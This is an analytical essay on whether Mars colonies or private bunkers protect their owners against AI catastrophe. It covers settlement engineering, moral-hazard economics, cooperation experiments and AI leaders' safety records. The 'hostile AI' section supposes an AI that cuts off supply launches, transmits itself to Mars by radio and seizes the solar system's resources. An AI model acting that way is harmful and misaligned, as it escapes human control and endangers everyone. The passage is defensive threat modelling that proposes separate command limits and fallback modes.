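Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, questioned the plan in about 2012, when he talked with Musk in the canteen while visiting Musk's rocket factory near Los Angeles. *Vanity Fair* described the conversation in 2017, in a passage that Taylor reposted on a website for financial advisers. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), by Musk's biographer, and *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), by *New York Times* reporters, also recount it. Peter Thiel gave his version to the columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025, and New Savanna (2025) reproduces that part of the interview.

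| Account | Musk's reason for Mars | Who raised the danger of AI | Did Hassabis say AI could follow? | Musk's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vanity Fair*, reposted by Taylor | A bolt-hole if AI turns on humanity, among other reasons | Musk | Yes | Still anxious; says there are scenarios where AI wouldn't follow |
| Isaacson | World war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation | Hassabis | Not mentioned | Silent for almost a minute |
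| Metz and colleagues | Overpopulation and other dangers | Hassabis | Yes | Speechless |
| Thiel, in New Savanna | Making humans an interplanetary species | Hassabis | Yes | "Went quiet" |

The accounts disagree mainly on whether Musk had already thought about AI. In the 2017 account he gives it as a reason for going to Mars, while in both 2023 accounts it is news to him. The 2017 account is the closest to the event, though it still came about five years later. But Isaacson, and Metz and colleagues, both report that Musk soon invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, which fits his having just heard a disturbing new argument. Thiel's version adds the least evidence, because none of the accounts places Thiel at the lunch and he called his own version "the rough conversation".

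Thiel also claimed that Musk did not absorb the point until 2024. In Thiel's account, quoted by Gizmodo, Musk told him over dinner that year that there was "nowhere to go". Two hours later, Thiel inferred from this one remark that Musk no longer believed in Mars as a political alternative, because the American government and "woke A.I." would follow the settlers. In May 2025, Musk told Fox News that colonising Mars was essential to civilisation's long-term survival, according to UnHerd (2025).

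### Could a settlement be ready in time?

Musk was wondering how long people had to build a sustainable colony before an AI apocalypse when Isaacson visited him in the spring of 2023. SpaceX has since put the Moon first. In February 2026 Musk wrote that a "self-growing city" there might take less than ten years and a city on Mars more than 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority*. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive two days later. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months, and the trip takes six months, so engineers would learn from failures on Mars much more slowly.

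Musk's projected Mars landing was further away in 2026 than it had been in 2016. In 2016 he suggested a landing by 2018, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* reports that he later planned to send five uncrewed Starships, SpaceX's largest rocket, in 2026 and people in 2028. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a target of 2028 for the first uncrewed cargo flights and no date for a colony. By December he expected an uncrewed landing in five or six years, according to IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026).

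The Moon dates are slipping too. SpaceX told investors early in the year that it was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, Reuters reported. Musk now hopes for 2028, with a fair chance of landing people by the end of that year. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released its satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). The rocket still has "major capabilities to demonstrate" before Moon and Mars missions, including refuelling in orbit, which both journeys require, according to Jones (2026) in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*.

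AI developers expect to reach AGI before there is a city on Mars. In August 2026 Google's leaders signalled that AGI was within reach, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Hassabis has spoken of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which machines speed up their own development. Heads of AI companies have reasons to sound confident, and so does Musk. But even if AGI were 15 years away, it would arrive before the earliest date Musk has given for a city on Mars.

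A refuge can't save anyone if the catastrophe comes before it is ready. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a review from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates how much protection is lost through delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing everyone on Earth over the next century, spread evenly, and a colony would have a 90% chance of surviving such an event. A colony that was ready today would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If it took 30 years to become independent, it would cut the chance by 0.63 points. The danger from AI may instead come early. If it halved every ten years (an invented rate), only an eighth of it would be left after 30 years, and the colony would cut the risk by about 0.11 points.

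### What self-sufficiency requires

A settlement is self-sufficient if it could lose all contact with Earth and still keep its people alive, replace its equipment and raise new generations. The French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 people might be enough, by comparing the hours of work that survival requires with the hours a group could supply. Musk usually says a million. Salotti assumes that settlers share tools and buildings and make a narrow range of goods, while a million people might run something like a whole industrial economy.

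SpaceX's board has tied part of Musk's pay to colonizing Mars. For him to receive the full award, Mars must have a permanent colony of at least a million people and SpaceX must be worth $7.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Neither condition requires the colony to be able to survive without Earth.

Turyshev examines a settlement of 1,000 residents, growing by 1% a year. It would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident every year, including 1.5 tonnes to replace worn-out equipment. If each ship could land 100 tonnes, delivering the equipment would take 39 landings in each 26-month cycle, before counting food or passengers. Making the equipment on Mars would avoid most of those flights but raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. That is almost 20 kilowatts per person, compared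 with less than one kilowatt per person in the Kansas silo.

Local factories would also depend on parts from Earth for a long time. In a separate example, a plant making 100 tonnes of goods a year cuts deliveries from Earth over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. The remaining imports matter more than their weight suggests, because a settlement with plenty of steel can still fail for lack of a sensor, a seal or a catalyst. Turyshev notes that settlers could print tools and simple parts, but nobody has shown that they could make all their own electronics and medicines.

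A Mars settlement would have to recycle its air and water with very little loss. A thousand people use about 35 kilograms of oxygen an hour. That is about 2,900 times the peak output of MOXIE, an experiment that made up to 12 grams an hour from the Martian atmosphere. If the settlement recovered 98% of its oxygen, it would need to make only 0.7 kilograms an hour, which is still 58 times MOXIE's peak. Recycling plants also need spare capacity. If the water plant were down for ten days in every 35, it would have to process 35 days' waste in the other 25, or 1.4 times the normal flow. When Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, ran short of oxygen, its managers could have more delivered by road, but a settlement on Mars could not.

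The largest unknown is whether people can have healthy children on Mars. Gravity there is 38% of Earth's, and no one has studied human pregnancy or childhood at that level. In one mouse experiment, the lowest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions was 67% of Earth's, although this does not establish a threshold for humans. Radiation is easier to handle. Builders would need to pile about six tonnes of material over every square metre of the settlement to keep the cosmic-ray dose down to the level in Turyshev's example.

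Turyshev regards a first human expedition within 10 to 20 years as an optimistic possibility, puts lasting occupation and industry decades later, and concludes that nobody can yet say when a settlement could be independent of Earth. AI might greatly speed up the engineering, by designing factories or running the robots that build them, but it could do less about the biology. A child born on Mars in 2045 would not reach 20 until 2065, and doctors would want to see whether that generation could have healthy children of its own. If AI did make the settlement possible sooner, powerful AI would exist before the refuge did.

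### Mass unemployment and a seizure of power

Mars would do little for anyone worried about mass unemployment. A young settlement would depend on money from Earth, so a slump, a wealth tax or a hostile legislature could stop its supply flights. An independent settlement would be safe from riots on Earth, but its own people could still lose their jobs to machines. Musk expects abundance, and said in the December interview that a "universal epic income" would let anyone go to the Moon or Mars if they wanted to.

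Distance is more useful against a seizure of power. A regime on Earth might have to wait up to 26 months to send police to Mars, and the trip would take another half a year. But until the settlement could feed itself, the regime would not need to send anyone, because it could hold back supply ships and wait.

The settlers would also be at the mercy of whoever ran the settlement. Becker, in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, points out that they would rely on SpaceX even for air. Musk holds 85.1% of the company's votes. The terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, declare Mars a "free planet" beyond the authority of any Earth government, which Becker says violates space treaties. People who oppose a ruler on Earth can hide with friends or cross a border, but settlers on Mars could not even go outside without equipment. If the settlement were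 independent, Earth's governments, the only authority that might help them, would have no power there, so the settlers would be unprotected unless they had already divided control of the air, water and power among themselves.

### Infrastructure collapse

Until a Mars settlement became self-sufficient, it would be one of the worst places to spend an infrastructure collapse. A country with damaged power stations still has air, soil and rivers, while the settlement would depend on deliveries from Earth. If one launch opportunity were missed, shipments would be 52 months apart, and insulin would usually expire well before the next ship arrived.

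Once the settlement could survive without imports, it would be a good backup against a collapse on Earth, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The six-month journey would act as a quarantine, since most infections would become apparent before landing. But a collapse or nuclear war would very probably leave survivors on Earth too, for example in Australia or New Zealand, and many more of them than Mars could hold.

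### A hostile AI

A hostile AI could defeat a dependent settlement from Earth by stopping the supply launches. It could also reach Mars faster than people could. A one-terabyte AI system sent over a radio link at 10 megabits a second would arrive in about nine days. It would need suitable computers on Mars, which a settlement might well have.

Settlers would probably depend on AI more than most people on Earth do. A radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an engineer on Earth could not steer a robot away from a collision or close a leaking valve in time. Machines on Mars would have to make such decisions. Fortune reports that Optimus, the humanoid robot made by Musk's car company Tesla, could be among the first cargo SpaceX sends, in which case AI would reach Mars before the settlers hoping to escape it.

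None of this requires putting a general-purpose AI in charge of the air supply. Turyshev recommends separate limits on what each system can command, fallback modes that keep people safe, and more than one way to control essential equipment. Settlers could also refuse software updates from Earth or switch off their receivers. Like people in a disconnected bunker, they would lose medical advice and news, and they would have to inspect every ship for infected computers. A self-sufficient settlement could do this for years, but one that depended on Earth would have to stay in contact to order supplies.

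*Vanity Fair* did not record which scenarios Musk had in mind when he said that AI might not follow. In one plausible case, an AI kills everyone on Earth and then breaks down because nobody is left to maintain it. An independent Mars would then be a real backup. In another, people contain the AI after great losses, and Mars would be a useful source of help. Mars would offer much less protection against an AI that tried to take the energy and materials of the whole solar system, because it would take those of Mars too.

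### Mars or a refuge on Earth?

Turyshev compares the two by asking how much more often people would survive on Mars than through prevention and protection on Earth. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone, q the chance that Mars would preserve humanity if it happened, and e the chance that spending on Earth would prevent the loss. If neither project has other benefits, Mars is the better choice only if

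p × (q − e) > extra cost of Mars / value of avoiding the loss

In Turyshev's example, the right-hand side is 0.001 and e is 0.5. If q is 0.9, the chance of catastrophe has to be above 0.25% for Mars to be worth the money. If q is 0.6, it has to be above 1%. If q is no higher than e, Mars isn't worth the money at any level of risk.

Many people who worry about AI think the chance of extinction is well above 1%, so their main objection to Mars should be about q rather than cost. q is zero until the settlement is independent of Earth, and it may stay close to zero afterwards if the AI can cross space.

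Surviving in a refuge on Earth would be much easier than surviving on Mars. Its occupants would need to last only until they could go outside, where they would have breathable air and normal gravity. Settlers on Mars would have to keep every essential machine running indefinitely, or build ships and return to Earth with bodies that might have developed in weak gravity. Governments could also build underground refuges within years. Jebari's would cost about $20 billion at the top of his range, while the shares Musk would receive for a million-person colony were worth $165 billion in June. Mars would offer better protection only if a disaster killed everyone on Earth, including people in well-built refuges, but did not reach Mars.

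Baum and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by adding a refuge to space missions that would happen anyway for science, politics or business. If SpaceX sends people to Mars for its own reasons, the refuge might cost relatively little extra. But a commercial settlement would have little reason to pay for independence from Earth. Turyshev observes that cheaper transport from Earth makes living in space more practical but weakens the short-term incentive to manufacture there. If Starship works as well as Musk hopes, medicines and computer chips may be so much cheaper to import than to make on Mars that nobody builds factories for them.

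## Does believing in a refuge weaken the incentive to reduce risk?

A refuge can affect other people before any disaster happens, because an owner who expects to be safe may do less to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. The effect on AI risk is negligible if the owner has little influence over that risk, but it might not be if the owner runs an AI company or could pay for a large safety programme.

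### Preventing a loss or reducing it

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the theory in 1972. They distinguished self-protection, or prevention, which is spending that makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, spending that makes the loss smaller if it happens. Rewiring an old house is self-protection against fire, and keeping valuables in a fireproof safe is self-insurance. With AI, safety research is self-protection and a bunker is self-insurance.

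The blog Healthcare Economist gives their equations. A person with wealth I spends an amount e on prevention. The chance of losing L is p(e), which falls as e rises, and U measures how well off the person feels with whatever wealth is left. The person chooses e to make this sum as large as possible:

[1 − p(e)] × U(I − e) + p(e) × U(I − L − e)

An extra dollar spent on prevention makes a loss slightly less likely. That reduction is worth more when the loss would leave someone much worse off, so anything that reduces the harm from the loss, such as insurance or a bunker, usually makes prevention less worthwhile.

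Insurance from a company can also encourage people to reduce risk. Suppose a $500,000 house has a 2% chance of burning down each year, so a fair premium is $10,000. Safer wiring would cost $3,000 a year and halve the chance of fire. If the insurer checks the wiring and cuts the premium to $5,000, the owner saves $2,000 a year by rewiring. If the insurer charges everyone $10,000, a fully insured owner who rewired would spend $3,000 a year and get nothing back.

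This is why the model's predictions differ for different kinds of protection. Courbage (2001) summarises the results in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. Market insurance and self-insurance replace each other, but market insurance and self-protection can increase together. That happens only if insurers monitor and reward prevention. Ehrlich and a later co-author, Yong Yin, called this "rather unlikely" for typical health policies, in a passage that appears in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*

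Bunker builders don't give discounts to customers who pay for AI safety research, and a bunker costs the same to build whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20%. A refuge and prevention are therefore substitutes if they deal with the same disaster and prevention makes the refuge neither cheaper nor more effective. Under those conditions, having a refuge weakens the incentive to pay for prevention, and someone who thinks prevention has made a disaster unlikely has less reason to buy a bunker.

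Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, dispute the point about cost. They apply the model to whole countries, using the example of an island that can build dikes against floods and store food for flood years. If floods come every six years, the islanders have to save a fifth of the emergency supply in each of the five dry years. If higher dikes reduce this to a flood every 11 years, they need to save only a tenth a year. Prevention therefore makes self-insurance cheaper, and a government that notices the saving will pay for both. But if the dike builders overlook it, and insurance at a fair price already covers the whole loss, they see no benefit in dikes and build none. Ihori and McGuire conclude that countries pay far too little attention to prevention, though they deduce this from theory and do not test it against real budgets.

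The objection applies to floods, which keep coming back. It is weaker for a disaster that could happen only once, because the owner has to pay for the whole bunker in advance, however long the wait. A delay might add to the cost, since the owner would have to keep replacing the diesel and food.

The chance that a refuge will fail complicates the theory further. *Reliability of Risk Management* (Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg, 1991) showed that market insurance and self-insurance need not be substitutes if the protection is unreliable, and the same may be true of a refuge and prevention. Someone whose bunker door jams has lost both the money and the protection, so a cautious owner may want another safeguard.

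### When a $150 million contribution stops paying

A simpler version in money shows how large the effect could be. Let p be the chance of disaster, L the owner's loss if it happens, and s the share of that loss that the owner thinks a refuge would save. If prevention lowers p by an amount Δp, the owner's private gain is

Δp × (1 − s) × L

Suppose a billionaire would lose $20 billion in a disaster, and could make it one percentage point less likely by giving $150 million. Without a refuge, the expected gain is 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million, which is more than the contribution. If the billionaire thinks a refuge would prevent half the loss, the expected gain falls to $100 million, which is less than the contribution.

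| Share of the loss the owner expects to save (s) | Private gain from prevention | Gain after paying $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $50 million |
| 0.25 | $150 million | Nothing |
| 0.5 | $100 million | −$50 million |
| 0.9 | $20 million | −$130 million |

The formula does not include the refuge's price, so a $10,000 tent would weaken the incentive as much as a $100 million bunker if its owner believed just as strongly that it would protect them.

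A careful owner would probably choose a fairly low s. If a refuge had a one-in-three chance of working, as in the example with five conditions, and saved everything when it worked, s would be 0.33 and the gain $134 million, so the contribution would not be worth making. But a refuge protects its owner's life better than it protects a fortune held in shares. If half of the $20 billion is wealth that the refuge can't save, s falls to about 0.16, the gain rises to about $167 million, and the contribution is worth making again.

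The owner's decision depends on the value of s they believe in, even if it is wrong. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% and the refuge would save only 5% of the loss, but its owner expects it to save 50% and so refuses to contribute. The owner's average loss is then 0.02 × 0.95 × $20 billion, or $380 million. Without a refuge, the same person would contribute $150 million and face an average total cost of $350 million, including the contribution. The false belief therefore leaves the owner $30 million worse off, before counting the price of the refuge, and leaves everyone else with twice the risk they would face if the owner had contributed.

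A refuge weakens its owner's incentive to prevent a disaster only if the owner thinks it would protect them from that disaster. Owners who agree with Altman that no such preparation would help if AGI went wrong have as much private reason to prevent a hostile AI as they would without a refuge. They might still worry less about riots or a long blackout. The most harmful belief would be that a bunker or a city on Mars offers good protection from a hostile AI, because that disaster could kill the most people outside.

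The formula also applies to actions that raise the risk. Suppose the head of an AI company could earn an extra $150 million by releasing a system early, which would make a disaster one percentage point more likely. The private cost would be $200 million without a refuge and $100 million with one that saved half the loss, so the early release would be worthwhile for them only if they had the refuge. Moral hazard is mainly a worry about people in this position, because an ordinary citizen can barely change p and so would personally gain almost nothing from trying to prevent a disaster, with or without a bunker.

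A refuge owner who becomes more afraid of a disaster may spend more on the refuge without spending more on prevention. Money spent on prevention doesn't help if the disaster happens anyway, and it leaves the owner slightly poorer in the situation they fear. A refuge is useful in that situation.

Concern for other people can outweigh all of this. If N other people would die and the owner values each of their lives at v dollars, the gain becomes

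Δp × [(1 − s) × L + N × v]

A private refuge does not reduce N × v. When s is 0.5, the contribution is worthwhile if N × v is more than $5 billion. That requires v to be more than about 63 cents for a disaster that would kill eight billion people, and more than $50,000 for one that would kill 100,000. An owner who cares even slightly about strangers should therefore pay to prevent human extinction, however good the bunker is.

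However, people do not usually multiply this way. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A bunker owner who feels much the same about a thousand deaths as about a billion may not feel strongly enough about either to offset the motivation lost by feeling personally safe.

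### Private solutions in the laboratory

Researchers at Leiden University have tested whether people cooperate less when they can pay to protect only themselves from a shared danger. In their example, villagers who expect a flood can either build one dam together, which also protects neighbours who paid nothing, or each build a dam around their own house.

In *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (2019), Gross and De Dreu turned this choice into a game for 160 people in 40 groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each player received 10 points and could keep them, put them into a private pool or put them into a shared one. At the end, players lost everything they had kept unless the group had put 160 points into the shared pool or they had reached a private target. Over five versions, the private target varied from 40 to 80 points. A fair share of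 the group's target was 40, so acting alone took between one and two times as many points as cooperating.

When acting alone cost twice as much as acting together, 80% of players solved the problem together. When it cost the same, 99% solved it alone, which wasted nothing. Most of the waste came at costs between these two, because groups usually cooperated only if acting alone cost at least 70% more. Some players paid towards the shared target while others in the same group paid for themselves, so the group spent more than it needed to. Across all versions, cooperation would have saved a group 45 points on average.

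In some groups, players could give up one point to punish another player by taking away three. More groups reached the shared target when punishment was allowed, but they lost so many points to it that they ended up poorer overall. The most generous contributors mainly punished the players who were acting alone, who then retaliated. Free riders, who contributed little to either pool, mostly escaped punishment.

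*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) added rich and poor players. It put 200 people into 50 groups of four. In half the groups, each player had 90 points a round. In the rest, two players had 120 and two had 60. The shared solution required 180 points. The private one required between 45 and 75, or was not available.

Without a private solution, 78% of groups managed to cooperate. When one was available for 45 points, none of the equal groups cooperated, and only 26% of the unequal groups did. Richer players often contributed nothing to the shared pool, so poorer players had to make up the difference or risk losing everything. Richer players who showed more concern for other people's welfare in a separate test contributed more.

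The players also voted on whether to let an outsider decide for the whole group, which is the part of the experiment most like regulation. Among the poorer players, 51% were in favour, compared with 37% of the richer ones. The richer players had a reason to object, since the outsiders tended to choose the shared solution and make them pay more of the cost. A billionaire who feels safe might oppose AI regulation for a similar reason.

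But people who buy private protection are not necessarily selfish. In the 2019 experiment, how much players cared about others did not predict how much they spent on protecting themselves. Those who spent more may have doubted that the group would reach its target, though Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that they could not separate this doubt from a fear of being exploited or a preference for independence.

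The experiments are fairly good evidence that private solutions draw people away from shared ones, but billionaires face a different choice. In the first experiment, private protection took 40 to 80 of a player's 100 points, which left less to give to the group. A $5 million shelter takes 0.025% of a $20 billion fortune, so its owner can easily pay for prevention too. Private protection also always worked in the game, but a refuge might fail. Players couldn't get rich by making the flood more likely, whereas the head of an AI company might get rich by taking risks.

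The evidence is also thin. Both experiments came from the same lead researcher and university, and players in the second earned an average of €11.60. *Developmental Patterns in Cooperative Contexts* notes that researchers have studied self-reliance less than free-riding. The effect of wealth is uncertain. According to *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, there is evidence that wealth makes people less cooperative, but also that it can make them more generous to people who have less.

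### Legislators with sons of draft age

The best evidence about people with real power comes from the United States Congress. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares how legislators with draft-age sons and legislators with daughters of the same age voted on conscription in the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Since the sex of a child is close to random, the two groups should have voted alike if the draft risk to their own children made no difference. The main sample covers 140 votes, 2,287 legislators and 5,737 children.

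On average, legislators supported conscription in 58% of their votes. Having a son of draft age reduced this support by 7 to 11 percentage points. McGuirk and colleagues also found that legislators were 12.7 points more likely to vote for conscription a year after their youngest son became too old for the draft than a year before.

A legislator might learn what conscription does to families from having a son at risk, but would not forget it when the son passed the age limit. A change of vote soon after that birthday therefore looks much more like self-interest.

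A legislator whose son is too old for the draft is like someone with a refuge that works perfectly. If private safety affects how powerful people vote on sending other people's children to war, it could plausibly also affect how fast they decide to develop AI. The effect on votes was moderate, however. A refuge with an effect of the same size would change the decisions of about one in ten influential people.

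The effect might be larger in a company. Legislators answer to voters, and those with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, when conscription was popular. The head of a company doesn't face a public election, and may be able to make a decision alone that would take hundreds of votes in Congress.

Another result suggests that exposing leaders to a danger may not make them prevent it. Legislators with sons at risk of being drafted opposed laws that could send those sons to fight, but they were no less hawkish on measures unrelated to the draft. By analogy, AI leaders who felt personally in danger might look for a better bunker instead of trying to make everyone safer, so taking away their refuges would not guarantee that they did more to prevent a catastrophe.

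### Do protected people become careless?

Road safety research on risk compensation, the tendency to behave more dangerously when one feels better protected, gives some reason to doubt that moral hazard is strong. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Later studies mostly contradict such a large effect. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states before and after they made seat belts compulsory, and found that belts saved people in cars without significantly increasing deaths among other road users. In 2019 Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of cycle helmets and found little or no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks.

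AI executives may be more likely than cyclists to respond to protection by taking more risks. James Hedlund, a traffic safety researcher, suggested in 2000 that people do this when they notice the protection, when it affects them, when they have something to gain from extra risk, and when nobody closely controls their behaviour. Riding recklessly saves a cyclist a few minutes, while overtaking a rival may earn an AI executive billions. An executive who has built a bunker also knows about it, and may face few legal limits on how to overtake rivals.

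Climate researchers have studied a closer parallel. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and critics fear that the prospect of it will reduce support for cutting emissions. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues tested this with more than 650 people in Germany, who could pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about geoengineering paid more than those who had not, apparently because the technology alarmed them.

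Other studies have found the effect that critics fear. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported in 2017 that Americans who read about some methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air felt less threatened by climate change, which lowered their support for cutting emissions. In 2019 Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that people who read about geoengineering as a major solution were less worried and less supportive of cutting emissions.

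These results fit together if a technical fix makes people complacent only when they trust it. An owner's confidence in a refuge would then matter more than the refuge itself, as in the formula. But the participants in these studies were members of the public, and most of them risked little or no money. They were also considering technologies that would protect everyone. A refuge protects only its owner, so an owner who cares about other people still has a reason to prevent the disaster.

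The German result also supports an argument for preparing, which is that it makes a danger more vivid. Somebody who buys gas masks and works out how many months the food will last has to imagine the disaster in detail, and may become more determined to prevent it. The American shelter campaign of 1961 may have had this effect. Less than two months after Kennedy's letter in *Life*, tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against nuclear testing, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in the autumn of 1961, which is a simpler explanation for the protests. The effect on a refuge owner might also be brief, because the owner may regard the danger as dealt with once the bunker is finished.

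### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman described a related problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a company or a country can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). When leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most effectively may be the first to go. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries. Similarly, a billionaire with a farm in New Zealand may do less to protect the American electricity grid.

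However, being able to leave can make it safer to speak up. Suppose an owner could make a seizure of power one percentage point less likely by opposing a would-be dictator. This would be worth $200 million to the owner, but retaliation would cost $250 million on average, so without an exit plan the owner stays quiet. If a foreign home would halve the owner's loss from a seizure of power and cut the cost of retaliation to $80 million, the gain from opposing the dictator falls to $100 million but now exceeds the cost. Leonid Nevzlin, the Yukos shareholder who moved to Israel, could criticise the Russian government freely while his former partner was in prison. This argument is much weaker for AI safety research, which seldom endangers its funders.

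Comparing refuge owners with other people would not show whether owning a refuge makes people do less to reduce risk, because worry about AI can lead people to do both. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 50% has a stronger reason to build a shelter than someone who puts it at 1%, and probably a stronger reason to work on AI safety too. Henry, who designed the filtered tent, works at a safety laboratory. If many owners were like him, owners would appear to do more prevention than non-owners, even if each of them would have done more without a refuge.

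A better test would follow the same people before and after they acquired a refuge, as McGuirk and colleagues followed legislators before and after their sons became too old for the draft. The results would be harder to interpret than those of the draft study, because a growing fear of AI could lead someone both to buy a refuge and to change their conduct, whereas legislators can't control when their sons become too old for the draft.

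## What have the people with refuges done about AI risk?

Nobody has done a before-and-after study of refuge owners, but the public record shows what six people who come up in most discussions of billionaire bunkers have done about AI. Their preparations differ a lot. Zuckerberg has a reinforced shelter, Altman has an off-grid ranch and supplies, and Thiel has foreign homes. Sutskever only proposed a bunker. Musk has plans for Mars but no confirmed refuge, and Hoffman comes up because he guessed how many billionaires had refuges.

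Some of their actions are hard to classify. Founding a careful AI company may put a safer system in the lead, or it may just add another competitor to the race.

### Altman, Sutskever and Musk

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. Its release of ChatGPT in 2022 sped up the commercial AI race.

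Altman continued to warn about AI, saying that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" and that he lost sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT had already done something really bad (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*). In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible for that research in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

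Sam Altman's position on regulation has changed. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 he urged Congress to reject such approvals and fund more government testing instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Altman already had his supplies and his land in Big Sur in 2016, so owning them cannot explain why his views changed later.

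Sutskever signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Altman. According to Hao's account on Slashdot, he had spent years working mostly on making AI more capable, but by the time he told new researchers about the bunker that summer, he was spending half his time on AI safety. He then co-led the team that OpenAI later dissolved. In November 2023 he voted to remove Altman as chief executive, which he soon regretted. It is unclear how much safety concerns influenced his vote.

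In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence* reports that he said it would be safe "like nuclear safety". Having no products removes one pressure to hurry, but the company is still trying to build a technology whose makers he thought would need protection. His case is some evidence against the idea that refuges lead people to neglect AI risk, because he talked about a bunker just as he was doing more safety work. A growing fear of AI could explain both.

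Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, when very few people funded it. In 2017 he told American state governors that they should regulate AI before it caused a disaster. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI. In August 2024 he supported a Californian bill on AI safety testing that OpenAI and Meta opposed. Yet xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the kind of safety report that its main rivals usually publish.

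### Zuckerberg, Thiel and Hoffman

Zuckerberg has never shown much fear of AI. In 2017 he called people who promoted doomsday scenarios about it "pretty irresponsible". In January 2024 he announced that Meta would try to build general intelligence and planned to let anyone download it. Supporters of open release say it lets outsiders find flaws and stops a few companies from controlling AI, while critics say a company cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The same month Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, and in September it funded a campaign group to oppose state regulation of AI.

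Thiel once funded the research of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later argued in a book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to the abstract of an article by Hagey (2025), Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress also contributed to the idea for OpenAI. Thiel was still supporting safety research more than two years after New Zealand made him a citizen, when he offered to match other people's donations to Yudkowsky's institute in the winter of 2013.

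He has since become one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation. The forum post *EA as Antichrist* summarises his reasoning. He believes that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising way out of stagnation. Someone with these beliefs would oppose regulation whether or not they had a house in Argentina.

Hoffman gave $10 million to a fund for research on AI ethics and governance in January 2017, the month *The New Yorker* published his guess about bunkers. He sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023 and co-founded another AI company, Inflection, in 2022. His 2025 book *Superagency* argues for releasing AI widely and correcting problems as they appear, a more optimistic view than Altman's.

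### A common test in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves AI models. He wanted the US government to exempt AI companies from competition law so they could coordinate. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Altman also promised to let outside evaluators check OpenAI's work, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

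Two days later Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI would not wait for them. OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases", or arguments that a system will be safe enough, before any training run it expects to make its models much more capable (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). The commitment to safety cases matters more than the endorsement because it applies even if no other company slows down, though OpenAI itself still decides which arguments are good enough.

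Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking others to wait, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also argued that companies should use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. If Meta does this, it could reduce the risk considerably.

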